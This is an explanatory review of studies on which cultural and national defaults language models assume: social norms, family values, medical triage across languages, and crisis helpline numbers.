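All four models estimated differences between societies at less than half the size the survey measured. Small samples exaggerate the spread of the survey's averages, but after correcting for this, the models' differences were still only 0.47 to 0.54 times as large as the survey's. Correlations between the models' estimates and the survey's averages across societies were low, and a similar correction raised them only to between 0.26 and 0.40.

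Within a society, the models spread their estimates 1.3 to 1.6 times as widely as people spread their ratings. They tended to exaggerate the differences between scenarios and understate the differences between countries, a pattern that caution with numbers alone doesn't explain. Claude Opus 4.6 had the smallest errors within societies but the lowest correlation across them, so a model that is good at estimating norms in general may still be poor at estimating how they vary.

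Changing the question made little difference. Compression stayed well below 1 when the researchers asked directly how appropriate a behaviour was, or used a scale from 0 to 100. They also asked GPT-5 about university students, in case the survey's many students explained the poor match, but the correlation rose only from 0.28 to 0.30.

### Why kissing is easier than talking

The models' answers correlated with the surveys much more strongly for some behaviours than for others. GPT-5's correlation across societies averaged 0.62 for kissing and 0.58 for flirting, compared with 0.11 for reading a newspaper and 0.07 for talking. The order of behaviours was similar for the other models.

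The survey also asked why someone might disapprove of each behaviour. The models did better on scenarios that more people called vulgar, rather than inconsiderate or lacking sense. This remained true after the researchers allowed for how much societies differ on each scenario, with correlations of 0.48 to 0.54.

Eriksson and colleagues suggest that training data represents cultural differences over vulgarity better because people discuss them more explicitly in text. Reporting bias would have this effect. A travel guide may warn couples not to kiss in public, but it is unlikely to mention whether people may read a newspaper in a restaurant.

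However, norms about kissing may also be easier to infer from other facts about a society. The survey found that vulgar behaviour is more acceptable in societies that prioritise care and liberty over loyalty, authority and purity. A model could probably predict a country's norms about kissing fairly well from how religious the country is, even if its training data contained nothing about kissing there. The researchers call their explanation provisional because they compared only 15 behaviours and did not count how often texts discuss them.

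### Development and language

The models' errors were smaller for more developed societies. After the researchers removed any general tendency to rate a society's scenarios too high or too low, the correlations between the remaining error and the Human Development Index ranged from −0.52 to −0.77. Taken alone, this seems to be strong evidence that models know rich countries better.

Much of this gradient may have another cause. In less developed societies, the average ratings of different scenarios tended to be closer together. The models generally spread their estimates too widely, so their errors would be larger in those societies even if they had learned each society's norms equally well. After the researchers adjusted for this and for how unusual each society's norms were, only a weak link with development remained for GPT-5 and Gemini, and no clear link for the other two models.

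The adjustment is inconclusive because development and the spread of ratings are so closely related (a correlation of 0.71) that their effects are hard to separate. It is also unclear why ratings are closer together in some societies. People there may really see less difference between the scenarios, or more of them may have answered carelessly. The share of participants who passed the survey's attention check varied widely between societies.

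A further analysis found no Western advantage in how well models reproduce how far a society's ratings differ from the average of all societies. When a Western society rated a scenario one point above that average, GPT-5's estimate was typically about 0.25 points above its own average. The figure for Asian societies was 0.38, and Asia also had the highest figure in the other three models.

In a test with 16 societies and 30 scenarios, asking in the local language raised the correlations across societies slightly, by 0.04 to 0.12. It also increased the differences between societies in the models' answers, but these differences did not always match those in the survey. Claude's compression score doubled from 0.41 to 0.82, which brought its spread close to the survey's, but its correlation rose only from 0.24 to 0.29.

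Algeria and Saudi Arabia are a useful comparison because the survey used the same Arabic questionnaire in both. None of the models reproduced the differences the survey found between the two countries, whether the question was in English or Arabic. An Arabic prompt may indicate that the user is probably an Arab, but it can't make up for missing information about how Algerians and Saudis differ.

### What the models assume when no country is named

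Eriksson and colleagues also asked each model to rate all 150 scenarios without naming a society. They compared the resulting default profile with the same model's estimates for the 90 named societies.

The United States was the closest match for GPT-5, GPT-5.4 and Gemini. Australia was the closest for Claude, with the United States just behind. Canada, New Zealand and Britain were also among the closest. The United States was not a typical society, ranking between 40th and 81st of 90 in how close it was to the average of the others.

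But the default profiles were not especially close to Americans' survey answers. When the researchers compared the profiles with each society's survey ratings, the United States ranked between 4th and 24th in closeness. The defaults therefore resemble the models' portrayal of American norms more than the ratings Americans gave.

An American default gives Americans an advantage only where the model is right about American norms. An American who doesn't mention her country will get roughly the answers the model would give about Americans, including its mistakes. GPT-4.5 made some large mistakes in the test by Strimling and colleagues. It estimated that Americans would rate reading in church at 2.7 on a scale from 0 to 9, but the real average was 6.4.

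The ranking of 4th to 24th is a rough measure, though, because a model's general tendencies, such as spreading its estimates too widely, affect its distance from every set of real ratings. These tendencies matter less when comparing two sets of answers from the same model. The default could therefore lean toward real American norms more than the ranking suggests.

The lean toward the models' own picture of the United States is also small. On a scale that spans five points, the default profiles were about 0.05 to 0.12 points closer to that picture than to the average of all named societies. When a society was named, the models' estimates missed the survey's averages by a mean of 0.68 to 0.93 points. In scenarios like these, the models' general errors would probably mislead a user in Lima more than their American default would. That may not hold for questions with a single correct local answer,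 such as when the tax year ends.

The prompts were in English, and some scenarios used American words such as "sidewalk" and "movies", so the models had some reason to assume an American user. Most of the other close matches are also mainly English-speaking countries. The test is therefore good evidence of what models assume in English, but it doesn't show that they would assume the same in Turkish. Mor-Lan and colleagues found that American answers often appear in other languages, which is better evidence of a default that doesn't depend on language.

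### Etiquette stories from 75 countries

The survey's behaviours had to make sense everywhere, which rules out many of the customs visitors find hardest. Rao, Yerukola and colleagues (2024) tested more specific rules in *NormAd*. They took etiquette norms for 75 countries from the Cultural Atlas, an Australian educational resource that draws on interviews with people from each community. They then used GPT-4 to turn the norms into 2,633 short stories that don't reveal the country.

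In one story, Michael finishes everything on his plate at a friend's dinner party to show how much he enjoyed the meal. The model has to say whether this was acceptable. In Egypt, according to the Cultural Atlas, leaving a little food on the plate is correct, so the right answer is "no". For other stories, the answer is "yes", or "neutral" if the action neither follows nor breaks a relevant norm.

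When the prompt gave only the country's name, the best models were right 51–56% of the time, compared with about a third for random guessing. Adding a general value to the prompt, such as appreciation for the host's effort, raised this to 59–63%. When the prompt stated the actual rule, GPT-4 scored 87.6% and Llama 2 70B 71.3%, while two human judges scored 95.6%.

The last result matters for the question of training data because a model that has just read the rule about leaving food doesn't need to have learned it from Egyptian web pages. If it still answers wrongly, the problem lies in how it applies the rule. The models had particular trouble with "neutral" stories, getting only 42% right even when given the rule. Some of these errors look minor. In one "neutral" story, Alex offers some of his lunch to a friend who arrives unexpectedly, which many people would call acceptable.

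The better models scored higher on English-speaking countries than on the group the researchers call African-Islamic, which includes Saudi Arabia. They also tended to label whatever the characters did as acceptable, and they were worst at norms about gifts, which often specify details such as number and colour.

These models are now several generations old. *Cultural Compass* (Cheng, Prabhakaran and colleagues, 2026) used NormAd's norms to test somewhat newer ones, and let them answer freely instead of choosing between labels. The prompts written for each norm asked for advice, opinions, explanations or pieces of writing, some with the country's name and some without. Another AI model then judged whether each answer broke a relevant norm.

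Naming the country didn't reliably reduce norm violations. For norms about how people treat each other, the violation rate fell from 22% to 16% for Gemini 2 Flash, stayed at 15% for GPT-4o, and rose from 4% to 7% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. All three models broke fewer norms from Western countries such as Sweden and New Zealand than from China or South Korea. The researchers present these figures as a demonstration of their method and haven't checked the AI judge against human experts.

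### Refusing politely in Iran

At the end of a taxi ride in Iran, the driver may say, "Be my guest this time." The passenger should insist on paying, because the offer is an example of taarof, a Persian system of ritual politeness in which people often don't mean their words literally.

In *We Politely Insist*, Gohari Sadr, Heidariasl and colleagues (2025) tested five models on 450 role-plays of this kind. About 70% of them call for taarof. For example, an employee whose boss offers him coffee should decline at first. In the others, taarof would be wrong. For example, a CEO would seem disrespectful if she refused a traditional drink that an employee had brought for everyone. GPT-4 scored whether each reply met the expectation, and its scores matched human judgments on 94% of a sample of 50.

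When a situation called for taarof, the models responded as expected only 34–42% of the time. Native Persian speakers scored 81.8%, people of Iranian heritage 60.0% and non-Iranians 42.3%, so the models did about as well as non-Iranians. When taarof was out of place, the models scored 76–93%. Their mistakes were seldom rude. An automatic politeness checker rated 84.5% of Llama 3 8B's replies as polite or somewhat polite, but only 41.7% were right for Iran.

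Asking in Persian helped far more than local languages did in the 90-society test. GPT-4o's accuracy rose by 33 percentage points, and DeepSeek V3's rose from 36.6% to 68.6%. Removing "in Iran" from the English prompts made almost no difference to the three larger models. They had evidently learned a good deal about taarof, but naming Iran in an English prompt didn't lead them to apply it.

Veselovsky and colleagues found the opposite. In their tests, an English question that named the country usually worked better than one in the local language. The results may differ because taarof consists largely of set exchanges. In Persian text, a ritual refusal often follows a ritual offer, so a model that predicts the next words can produce the refusal without explicit knowledge of Iranian etiquette. In English, the same offer looks like an ordinary kindness, which English speakers usually accept.

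Some correct answers came with bad reasons. In one role-play, a woman offers a colleague some of her lunch. GPT-4o declined, as taarof requires, but explained that sharing food in Iran is inappropriate "given our genders", which is not a rule of taarof. Scoring only whether the model declined would count this stereotype as cultural knowledge. Such stereotypes may partly explain why GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Haiku were both about 13 points more accurate when the user was a woman.

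Twelve examples in the prompt raised Llama 3's accuracy on taarof situations from 37.2% to 57.6%. Further training on a few hundred pairs of good and bad replies raised it to 79.5%, close to native speakers' score. Its accuracy also rose in situations where taarof was out of place, from 63.0% to 70.4%, so it had not just learned to refuse everything. However, GPT-4 wrote the additional pairs and judged the results, which may have favoured replies in its own style.

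### Training data and other explanations

Gohari Sadr and colleagues suggest that models did best on gifts because Chinese, Japanese and Arab etiquette also involves refusing a gift at first, so multilingual data is more likely to include the custom. This is plausible, but none of these studies inspected the models' training data. But gifts were the hardest category in NormAd, which shows that results depend heavily on whether the questions are about refusing a gift or choosing its colour.

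A shortage of text from some countries could explain several of the results. A model trained on little text about everyday life in Algeria would have to rely on text about other countries, so its estimates for different societies would look too similar. The better scores for kissing and the models' similarity to non-Iranians on taarof also fit this explanation.

But other causes could produce the same errors. The large gains from Persian prompts show that a model can contain relevant information without using it, and the errors in NormAd when the prompt states the rule show that it can fail to apply a rule it is given. In the 90-society test, the models may have been poor at converting what they had learned into accurate numbers, as Eriksson and colleagues point out. All four had also been post-trained, which may have changed how they describe other cultures.

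The age of the text could matter as well as its origin. The researchers asked the models to estimate how norms had changed over 20 years in 26 societies where an earlier survey had used many of the same scenarios. Gemini was right for 65% of scenarios and the other three models for between 46% and 52%. Always guessing that a norm had become more permissive would have been right for 56%. If models can't tell recent norms from those of 20 years ago, some of their errors about a country may come from old text rather than too little text.

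The companies behind the four models haven't released their training data, but researchers could give an open model such as Olmo 3 the survey's 150 scenarios and search its training data for text about the same behaviours in each country. That would show whether the model does better for countries where such text is more common.

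## Family obligations across languages and across models from different countries

The everyday norms in the 90-society survey mostly concern conduct around other people, such as eating on a bus. Family norms can involve bigger decisions, such as whether an adult son should turn down a job abroad to stay near his parents. A model's default answer to such questions could depend on the language of the prompt, the text it learned from or the country of the company that built it. These possibilities are hard to separate, because a Chinese company's model has probably learned from more Chinese text than an American company's model has.

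### GPT and ERNIE in English and Chinese

In *Cultural tendencies in generative AI* (2025), Lu, Song and Zhang gave the same psychological tests in English and Chinese to OpenAI's GPT-4 and to ERNIE 3.5, from the Chinese company Baidu. Some of the tests measured social orientation, which is whether a person puts their own goals first (independent) or gives priority to the group (interdependent). The models rated statements such as "I respect decisions made by my group", according to *Generative AI isn’t culturally neutral, research finds*, a summary from MIT Sloan, the business school where two of the researchers work.

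The test closest to family duty used pictures of two circles, one standing for a person and the other for a relative, friend or colleague. The pictures ranged from completely separate circles to almost completely overlapping ones. The model chose the picture that best represented the relationship, and more overlap counted as more interdependent.

The researchers ran each test 100 times in each language. Both models chose more overlap and gave the statements more interdependent ratings in Chinese than in English. Dolan (2026) reports in *A simple language switch can make AI models behave significantly differently* that the researchers call the effects "medium to large" by the standards of behavioural science. Those standards usually compare the difference between two averages with the spread of scores within each group. Here each group consists of repeated runs of one model, which probably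 vary much less than people do, so a "large" effect could still be a small difference on the rating scale.

The language of the prompt also affected GPT's advice. When asked to choose a slogan for an insurance company, GPT tended to recommend one about "your family's future" if the question was in Chinese and one about "your peace of mind" if it was in English.

Adding "You are an average person born and living in China" to the English prompts made the answers resemble those to Chinese prompts. The models could therefore give interdependent answers in English but didn't by default. ERNIE, like GPT, leaned toward independent answers in English, which suggests that the prompt's language mattered more than the developer's country.

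However, Sun and Wang (2025), in *The fragility of “cultural tendencies” in LLMs*, point out that each test had only 4 to 12 items. They ran similar tests with 30 to 60 items on eight newer models, four American and four Chinese, and found that language and country of origin both had negligible effects overall. Some models did respond to language, but in different directions. In a test about the causes of people's behaviour, Qwen's ratings were 0.57 points higher in Chinese on a seven-point scale, while those of GPT-4.1 and ERNIE 4.5 were about 0.18 points lower.

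These results are a weak test of the original finding. Lu, Song and Zhang had not released their test items, so Sun and Wang wrote their own. Their sample instructions told models not to make assumptions about cultural background, which could suppress the default they were looking for. In the test about behaviour, they asked models to answer as an average Chinese person in both languages, which could have the same effect. They also repeated the circles test with four items. ERNIE again answered differently in the two languages, but GPT did not.

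### Changing the language or naming the country

*Personalization, Personas, and Forecasting in Value Alignment* (Wedgwood, Thaker and colleagues, 2026) tests four newer models on a much larger set of questions. The 101 questions come from the World Values Survey, which has covered subjects such as religion, work and gender roles in many countries for decades. The researchers used seven languages and 13 combinations of language and country, such as Arabic in Egypt and Spanish in Mexico.

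They first measured the gap between a model's answer to the plain English question and the answers people gave, on a scale from 0 to 1. Then they changed the prompt and calculated

improvement = gap with the plain English question − gap with the new prompt

A positive score means the new prompt brought the model closer to the people surveyed. The table gives the average improvement for four kinds of prompt.

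| Model | Local language, no country | User is from the country | Answer as a person from the country | Predict such a person's answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | −0.005 | 0.007 | 0.031 | 0.073 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | −0.010 | 0.018 | 0.019 | 0.019 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.012 | 0.038 | 0.059 | 0.075 |
| Qwen3-235B | −0.034 | −0.007 | 0.020 | 0.034 |

Translating the question changed the answers by 0.11 to 0.14 on the same scale, but it moved three of the four models slightly further from the language's speakers. Naming the country worked better, especially when the prompt asked for a prediction. Even the best prompt removed only about a fifth of GPT-5.4's initial gap of 0.343. Part of the remaining gap is unavoidable, because the researchers compared a single answer from the model with the full range of people's answers.

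The improvements were largest on subjects such as religion, gender roles and work. This is mildly encouraging for family norms, which overlap with the first two.

Spliethöver, Lötfering and colleagues (2026), in *Cultural (In)Competence*, also found that a country's own language has no special advantage. They asked four models, in English, Dutch and Chinese, which stereotypes people recognise in the United States, the Netherlands and China. In 9 of the 12 combinations of model and country, at least one of the other two languages worked better than the country's main language. If language made no difference, this would happen in about 8.

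Altinisik and colleagues did find a clear benefit from asking in Arabic. They tested free-form advice, mostly on real users' questions, so their study is probably a better guide than the survey tests to what people see in a chatbot. The survey tests are better for comparing many countries.

### Placing models on a map of values

*Cultural Bias and Cultural Alignment of Large Language Models* (Tao, Viberg and colleagues, 2023), the best-known comparison of this kind, placed five OpenAI models on the Inglehart–Welzel cultural map. The map summarises a country's answers to ten questions, most of them from the World Values Survey, as two coordinates. One runs from "survival" values, which stress economic and physical security, to "self-expression" values, which include tolerance and gender equality. The other runs from traditional to secular values.

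To calculate the coordinates, the researchers standardised the survey answers and used principal component analysis, which finds the combinations of questions that best capture how answers vary. They rescaled the first two components:

x = 1.81 × PC1 + 0.38

y = 1.61 × PC2 − 0.01

They then asked each model to answer the same questions in the role of "an average human being", applied the same calculation to its answers, and measured the straight-line distance from the resulting point to each country's.

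The item most directly about family asks respondents to choose up to five qualities that children should learn at home, from a list that includes good manners, independence, hard work and obedience. The score is the difference between how many they choose from independence and determination and how many from obedience and religious faith. Someone who chooses only independence and obedience from these four gets zero. Two other questions cover abortion and whether greater respect for authority would be good.

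None of the ten questions is about divorce or what adults owe their parents. *The interplay of migration and cultural similarity between countries* describes the traditional end of the map as emphasising parent-child ties, and Tao and colleagues say that secular societies accept divorce more readily. A model's position on the map therefore suggests how it might answer questions on these subjects, but doesn't measure its answers.

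GPT-4o, the newest of the five models, was closest to Finland (a distance of 0.20) and furthest from Jordan (4.10). All five leaned toward self-expression values and were generally closest to English-speaking and Protestant European countries. When the prompt said that the respondent was born and lived in a particular country, GPT-4o's average distance from that country's real position fell from 2.42 to 1.57. For Jordan it fell from 4.10 to 0.36, but for Finland it rose from 0.20 to 2.43.

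OpenAI has since replaced these models. In September 2026, *Accurate in space, unreliable in time*, by Daryani, Bogen and Daepp, reported results for Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.6 Flash and Qwen3.6-Plus in 40 countries. They asked each model what proportion of people would choose each answer, which is fairer to compare with a country's average than a single answer is. Their map uses a different scale, on which the average country is 0.40 from the centre.

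When no country was named, the models' answers were on average 0.49 to 0.62 from a country's latest survey position. An answer at the centre of the map would have been closer, so the models' default is not a world average. Naming the country reduced the distance to between 0.15 and 0.24. Three of the four models still placed countries too far toward self-expression values. Thailand, Taiwan, South Korea and Japan were among the five countries with the largest errors.

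The three American models placed countries slightly too far toward the traditional end of the traditional–secular dimension, while Qwen placed them too far toward the secular end. The difference may be related to Qwen's Chinese origin, but one Chinese model is too few to tell.

The models mostly preserved the real differences between societies on the map, although Claude showed only 65% of the real spread on the traditional–secular dimension. On everyday etiquette, they showed less than half of the real differences. One possible reason for the better result on the map is that researchers have published results from the World Values Survey for decades. A model could have learned Jordan's position from articles about the survey without reading much by Jordanian families.

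The models' information also seems somewhat old. When the prompt gave no year, the survey that best matched Claude's answers was on average 7.0 years older than the latest one. For Gemini, the average gap was 4.5 years. This could matter for countries where attitudes to family are changing quickly.

### Whether a model's survey answers are reliable

A common objection to these tests is that small changes in a question can change a model's answer. In *Measurement Validity in LLM Cultural Alignment* (Nguyen and Ahmad, 2026), researchers put the ten map questions to 12 models in 30 wordings, which combined ten descriptions of the respondent with a neutral, friendly or combative tone. They also repeated one wording ten times. For each model and question, they calculated

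noise-to-signal ratio = (spread across repeats + spread across wordings) / spread between models

where each spread is a standard deviation. A ratio above 1 means that a model's own answers vary more than the average answers of different models do. This happened for 42% of the valid combinations of model and question. Changing the tone moved one model, Mistral-7B, by 2.4 units on the map, which is about GPT-4o's average distance from a country in the earlier study.

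Rearranging the answer options can also change how well a model appears to match a culture, according to research cited in *Computational Orientalism* (Shahid, 2026).

Llama 3.1 8B refused to answer the questions about homosexuality and abortion in every wording, so it could not be placed on the map. When a model refuses sensitive questions, researchers lose some of the answers most relevant to family life.

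One way to address sensitivity to wording is to average over many versions of a question, as Tao and colleagues did. They found no systematic effect of wording, but their versions differed only in phrases such as "typical person" and "average individual", not in tone. Daryani and colleagues instead asked for proportions, citing earlier tests in which such answers barely changed with the wording (correlations above 0.96). *Scenario-based Probing and Steering Cultural Values in Large Language Models* (2026) replaces direct questions with scenarios based on the same values, including obedience versus independence. This makes the test more like ordinary use, but the results could still depend on how the scenarios are worded.

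Another weakness of the noise-to-signal ratio is that it could reject a question on which the models share a strong default. If all 12 models gave nearly the same Western answer, the spread between them would be tiny, and even a little noise would produce a high ratio. The general Western lean was still visible, since all ten models that could be placed on the map fell in its self-expressive half under the neutral tone.

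Of the ten questions, the one about children's qualities had the lowest median ratio (0.00) and the one about abortion had the highest (1.38). Comparisons of what models say about raising children are therefore more reliable than comparisons of their views on abortion. Small differences between two models' overall positions on the map deserve little confidence.

### Models for India and models that speak more languages

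*Fluent but Foreign* (Agarwal, Shukla and colleagues, 2025) tested six models made for India, using nationally representative surveys and questions about cultural practices. The Indian models matched Indian values and practices no better than global models did, and sometimes did worse. Changing the prompt helped little. This suggests that a developer's country does not determine a model's values.

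The researchers think this is because the Indian models learned mostly from web-scale pretraining data from outside India, and small or translated local datasets can't overcome that data's Western bias.

Shahid also reports that, in this study, the average American's answers were closer to Indian values than those of any of the six models. A Western default alone would not explain this, so the models must also have made errors that moved their answers away from those of both Indians and Americans.

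Models that are better at a language don't reliably match its speakers' views more closely either. Rystrøm, Kirk and Hale (2025), in *Multilingual != Multicultural*, tested Google's Gemma models and several OpenAI models in English, Danish, Dutch and Portuguese. They asked each model to imagine surveying a group of people on topics including family, work and religion. They then used another model to count the imagined answers for and against, and compared the proportions with real surveys.

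Danish is a useful test case because nearly all its speakers live in one country. If pretraining text sets the default, a model's answers to Danish prompts should resemble those of Danes. If post-training, which is mostly in English, has more influence, the answers should be closer to those of Americans.

Gemma models with better language skills matched the surveys better in all four languages. For OpenAI's models, better skills brought no clear improvement outside English, and in some cases went with a worse match. The consistency of a model's answers predicted its match with the surveys better than its language skills did. Noise is again a concern, because a model can move closer to a survey simply by answering less erratically. The countries' real survey results were also similar, with correlations between 0.7 and 0.95 for most pairs, so a model with entirely American views could match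 Denmark fairly well.

Newer models have a similar problem with cultural facts. *MSQA* (2026) tested 21 models on 1,064 questions written from local sources in 11 language groups and found that a model can perform well in a language overall and still have large gaps in its knowledge of the culture.

Nguyen and Ahmad's results also suggest that models' values don't simply follow the developer's country. All four Chinese models they tested leaned toward self-expression values, as the Western ones did. On the traditional–secular dimension, the 1.5- and 3-billion-parameter versions of Qwen2.5 scored 3.77 and 3.96, but the 7-billion-parameter version scored −0.60. Models from one company therefore differed about as much as GPT-4o and Jordan. However, all the questions were in English, and the models might have differed more by country of origin if the questions had been in Chinese.

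### A test of developer location in the Middle East

Shahid proposes that a developer's location affects how a model represents cultures only if the model's training data is insulated from Western text. The proposal is meant to reconcile the Indian results with a study by Fenech-Borg and colleagues, which found that GPT-4 and ERNIE Bot each reflected the norms of its developer's country. It would explain both results if ERNIE learned mainly from Chinese text and the Indian models learned largely from the Western web.

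Shahid compared GPT-4 with Falcon3-7B-Instruct, a model from Abu Dhabi whose training data included Arabic. Each model answered 140 English prompts about the Middle East and three follow-up questions per prompt, for 1,120 exchanges across both models. Shahid used the Middle East Cultural Sensitivity Score, which draws on the literary scholar Edward Said's book *Orientalism*. It rates each conversation from 0 (best) to 3 (worst) on seven patterns, such as describing people in the region as passive or treating Western ideas as neutral analysis.

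Falcon averaged 2.18 and GPT-4 1.73. Falcon scored worse in 104 of the 140 pairs of conversations. Their scores differed most for describing people as passive (2.48 for Falcon, 1.52 for GPT-4) and were almost equal for treating Western ideas as neutral (2.58 and 2.49).

These results fit the hypothesis but are only a weak test of it. Falcon's data was not insulated from Western text, so the hypothesis predicts that the model's country of origin would make little difference. It also predicts that origin would matter more for a model whose data was insulated, but the study included no such model. Falcon is also far smaller than GPT-4, and smaller models tend to make cruder generalisations, which the scoring penalises. Shahid acknowledges this and recommends repeating the test with a Western model of similar size.

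The scores have other limits. A single AI model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, assigned them all, and no independent human raters checked their reliability. The conversations were all in English, so they don't show how Falcon answers in Arabic. They also cover how models explain a region, not whether a model would advise a daughter in Amman to consult her parents before accepting a job.

ERNIE is also difficult to use as evidence for the hypothesis. Shahid says every model capable of English must draw on corpora dominated by Western text, and ERNIE answers in English. In the tests by Lu, Song and Zhang, its answers also shifted with the prompt's language in the same direction as GPT's. Its Chinese answers could reflect Chinese text and its English answers Western text, even if its training data isn't insulated from Western text.

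A clearer test would train models of the same size on corpora with different amounts of Western text, and give them all the same post-training. The developer's location would then make no difference, because it can affect a model only through choices such as which text to include and whom to hire as raters. According to Spliethöver and colleagues, the Chinese company DeepSeek deliberately removed text that reflected specifically American views from the training data for its V2 model, and the model did worse on tests of American values as a result. This shows that a developer's choice of data can weaken an American default, but it doesn't show that the model learned Chinese family norms instead.

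## Which country models assume when they give safety and health advice

A crisis line number can be wrong for a user's country, unlike a view about how much adults owe their parents, on which people can reasonably disagree. When a model giving safety advice assumes the wrong country, the user may call a number that doesn't work, or wait for a clinic appointment when local doctors would have sent them to an emergency room.

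### One set of symptoms in six languages

Wong (2026), in *Implicit Geographic Inference in LLM Medical Triage*, tested whether the language of a question changes the medical advice a model gives. The question describes an imaginary 38-year-old who has had a headache for two weeks that painkillers don't relieve. The patient also has worsening blurred vision, morning nausea and occasional spots before the eyes. Wong chose these symptoms because they could come from either a tension headache or dangerous pressure inside the skull, so a small change in a model's assumptions might change its advice.

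Wong wrote the description separately in English, Spanish, Chinese, Hindi, Japanese and Arabic, and gave each version 30 times to Gemini 3.5 Flash, a Google model from May 2026. Wong instructed the model in English to rate the severity from 1 to 10 and to recommend an emergency room, a doctor's appointment or self-care. Wong then repeated the test with an extra sentence, in the language of the description, telling the model to assume the patient was in the United States.

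| Language | Average severity | Emergency room, no location given (%) | Emergency room, patient in the US (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 7.7 | 30.0 | 40.0 |
| Arabic | 8.0 | 30.0 | 90.0 |
| Chinese | 8.0 | 20.0 | 96.7 |
| Spanish | 7.8 | 13.3 | 70.0 |
| Hindi | 8.0 | 0.0 | 73.3 |
| Japanese | 8.0 | 0.0 | 46.7 |

The model rated the symptoms as about equally severe in every language, but it never recommended an emergency room in Japanese or Hindi. The percentages are rough because each condition had only 30 runs. The 95% confidence interval for the rate of emergency room recommendations is 17% to 48% in English and Arabic, and 0% to 11% in Japanese and Hindi. The difference between these two pairs is unlikely to be due to chance, but Chinese and Spanish could belong with either pair.

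### Whether the model infers a location

According to Wong, the model treats the language as a sign of where the patient lives and then applies that country's habits. Japanese patients usually go to a clinic first, while American doctors are more inclined to order urgent care, partly to protect themselves from lawsuits. In the formula for defaults, the language changes P(country | prompt).

Results from English descriptions with a foreign location support this explanation. The model's rate of emergency-room advice fell from 30% to 6.7% when it was told that the patient was in Tokyo, and to zero for Mumbai. The Tokyo result is somewhat uncertain because it compares 2 of 30 runs with 9 of 30. If the true rates were equal, a difference at least this large would arise by chance about 4% of the time.

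Alternatively, the Japanese description may have sounded less alarming, or the model may have understood it less well. To check, Wong had Gemini translate it into English and then give advice on the translation. Gemini recommended an emergency room in 11 of 30 runs (36.7%), about as often as for the original English, so the Japanese text contained the necessary information and Gemini could extract it. The evidence that language affects the advice by implying a location comes from the Tokyo and Mumbai prompts, not from this control.

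Two results don't fit the explanation well. The first is the result for Arabic. If the model uses Arabic as a sign that the patient lives in an Arab country, it apparently tells such patients to go to an emergency room as often as it tells English-speaking ones. Perhaps Arabic medical pages recommend this, but Wong offers no evidence that they do.

The second is the spread in the last column of the table. If the patient's country alone determined the advice, the six languages should give similar rates once the prompt places the patient in the United States. Instead they range from 40% in English to 96.7% in Chinese, so language still makes a large difference. A question in Chinese about a patient in America may suggest an immigrant or a tourist who has no regular doctor, for whom an emergency room could be the easiest place to get care. The extra sentence may also affect the answer more in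 a Chinese prompt, where it is unexpected, than in an English one.

The experiment also has only one author, one model and one set of symptoms. Repeating the same text 30 times shows how consistently the model answers it, but a different Hindi description of the same illness might have produced a different rate. No native speakers or doctors independently checked the descriptions. No doctors in the countries concerned gave their own recommendations either, so it is unknown whether 0%, 30% or 97% is closest to good practice anywhere.

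Wong thinks that Gemini learned national habits of care from its training data. This is likely, since Gemini gave different advice for Tokyo and for the United States, but Google has not released the data and the experiment can't separate the effects of pretraining from those of post-training. A user would also have no way to notice that Gemini had assumed a country, because its written reasoning described the same medical picture in every language and never mentioned location.

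### Language as a clue to where someone lives

Japanese is a good clue to a user's location because nearly all its speakers live in one country, but other languages are much less reliable. *Perspectives on Cross-Lingual Consistency in LLMs for Medical Questions* (Bui, Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a medical question in Spanish, which could come from a doctor in Madrid, a health worker in rural Oaxaca or a patient in Buenos Aires, each with different clinics and guidelines available. Developers still rely on language because every prompt has one, while few prompts describe the user's health system.

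Even a good clue to a user's country fails for some people. A Hindi speaker in San Francisco who described these symptoms without mentioning the city would probably get advice meant for India. Wong recommends that developers state the patient's country in the system prompt, the standing instruction a product gives its model, or have the model ask where the user is. The results with a US location suggest that this would change the advice a great deal but wouldn't make it the same in every language.

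Professionals disagree about whether medical answers should vary with language. Bui and colleagues surveyed 348 people in Germany, Spain and the United States who work in medicine, language technology or anthropology. Respondents chose between giving the same scientific answer in every language and adapting answers to the medical approaches of the culture where each language is used. Averaged over the three countries, 54% of medical professionals, 61% of language-technology researchers and 19% of anthropologists preferred the same answer in every language. Among medical professionals, the share was 65% in Germany and 43% in the United States.

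Wong recommends adapting the advice to the patient's location, whatever language they write in. Neither answer in the survey fits that view, because the question linked culture to language. Someone who wants a patient in Tokyo to hear about Japanese clinics may not want a Japanese speaker in Chicago to hear the same.

Some differences between languages are plainly errors. Bui and colleagues cite a 2026 study by Xu and Hu in which GPT-4o and Qwen3 underestimated the severity of depression in Chinese compared with English, and gave more stigmatising answers. No difference between health systems would justify either result. In Wong's test the severity ratings barely changed, so different local norms are a more plausible explanation there.

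### Crisis lines in the wrong country

Helpline numbers are a stricter test of which country a model assumes than triage advice, because there is little room to disagree about the right answer. In 2025, Pichowicz, Kotas and Piotrowski of Wroclaw Medical University in Poland published a test of 29 chatbots in *Scientific Reports*. They sent each one increasingly alarming messages, from feeling very depressed to being about to take an overdose. According to Scienceline's *Mental health chatbots struggle with suicide warning signs, study finds* (2026), 24 of the chatbots were made for mental health care and five were general ones, including ChatGPT and Gemini. None responded adequately, and of the 23 that suggested emergency care, 18 first gave the number of a service in another country.

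Pichowicz says in *AI in Mental Health Crisis*, Wroclaw Medical University's article about the study, that most of the chatbots gave American emergency numbers. When the researchers gave their location, only just over half of the chatbots gave the right number. He also told Science in Poland that wrong emergency numbers were the most common error (*Mental health chatbots fail to respond adequately to suicide risk*).

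An app that gives an American crisis line number to someone who hasn't mentioned a country is using a default, while one that gives a wrong number to someone who has said she is in Poland has failed to answer correctly for a stated country. Pretraining data with many American crisis pages and few Polish ones could cause both failures. But a developer could also have written an American number into the app's instructions, and testing the finished app can't distinguish between these causes.

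In *Between Help and Harm*, Arnaiz-Rodriguez, Baidal and colleagues (2025) sent five models about 2,000 messages from public mental-health datasets. The models were OpenAI's small GPT-4o mini and GPT-5 nano, Meta's Llama 4 Scout, xAI's Grok 4 Fast and the Chinese model DeepSeek V3.2. The researchers sent the messages from outside the United States, directly to the models rather than through an app, with no instructions and no information about the sender's location. They report that the answers often gave generic or American contact details. In one example, Llama 4 Scout referred the user to "the national Poison Help hotline" and gave the American number without naming the country.

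GPT-5 nano often listed helplines by region instead. This is sensible when the user's location is unknown, but a long list is harder to use in an emergency than one correct number. In the test by Mor-Lan and colleagues, models trained to follow instructions also tended to list several countries' answers.

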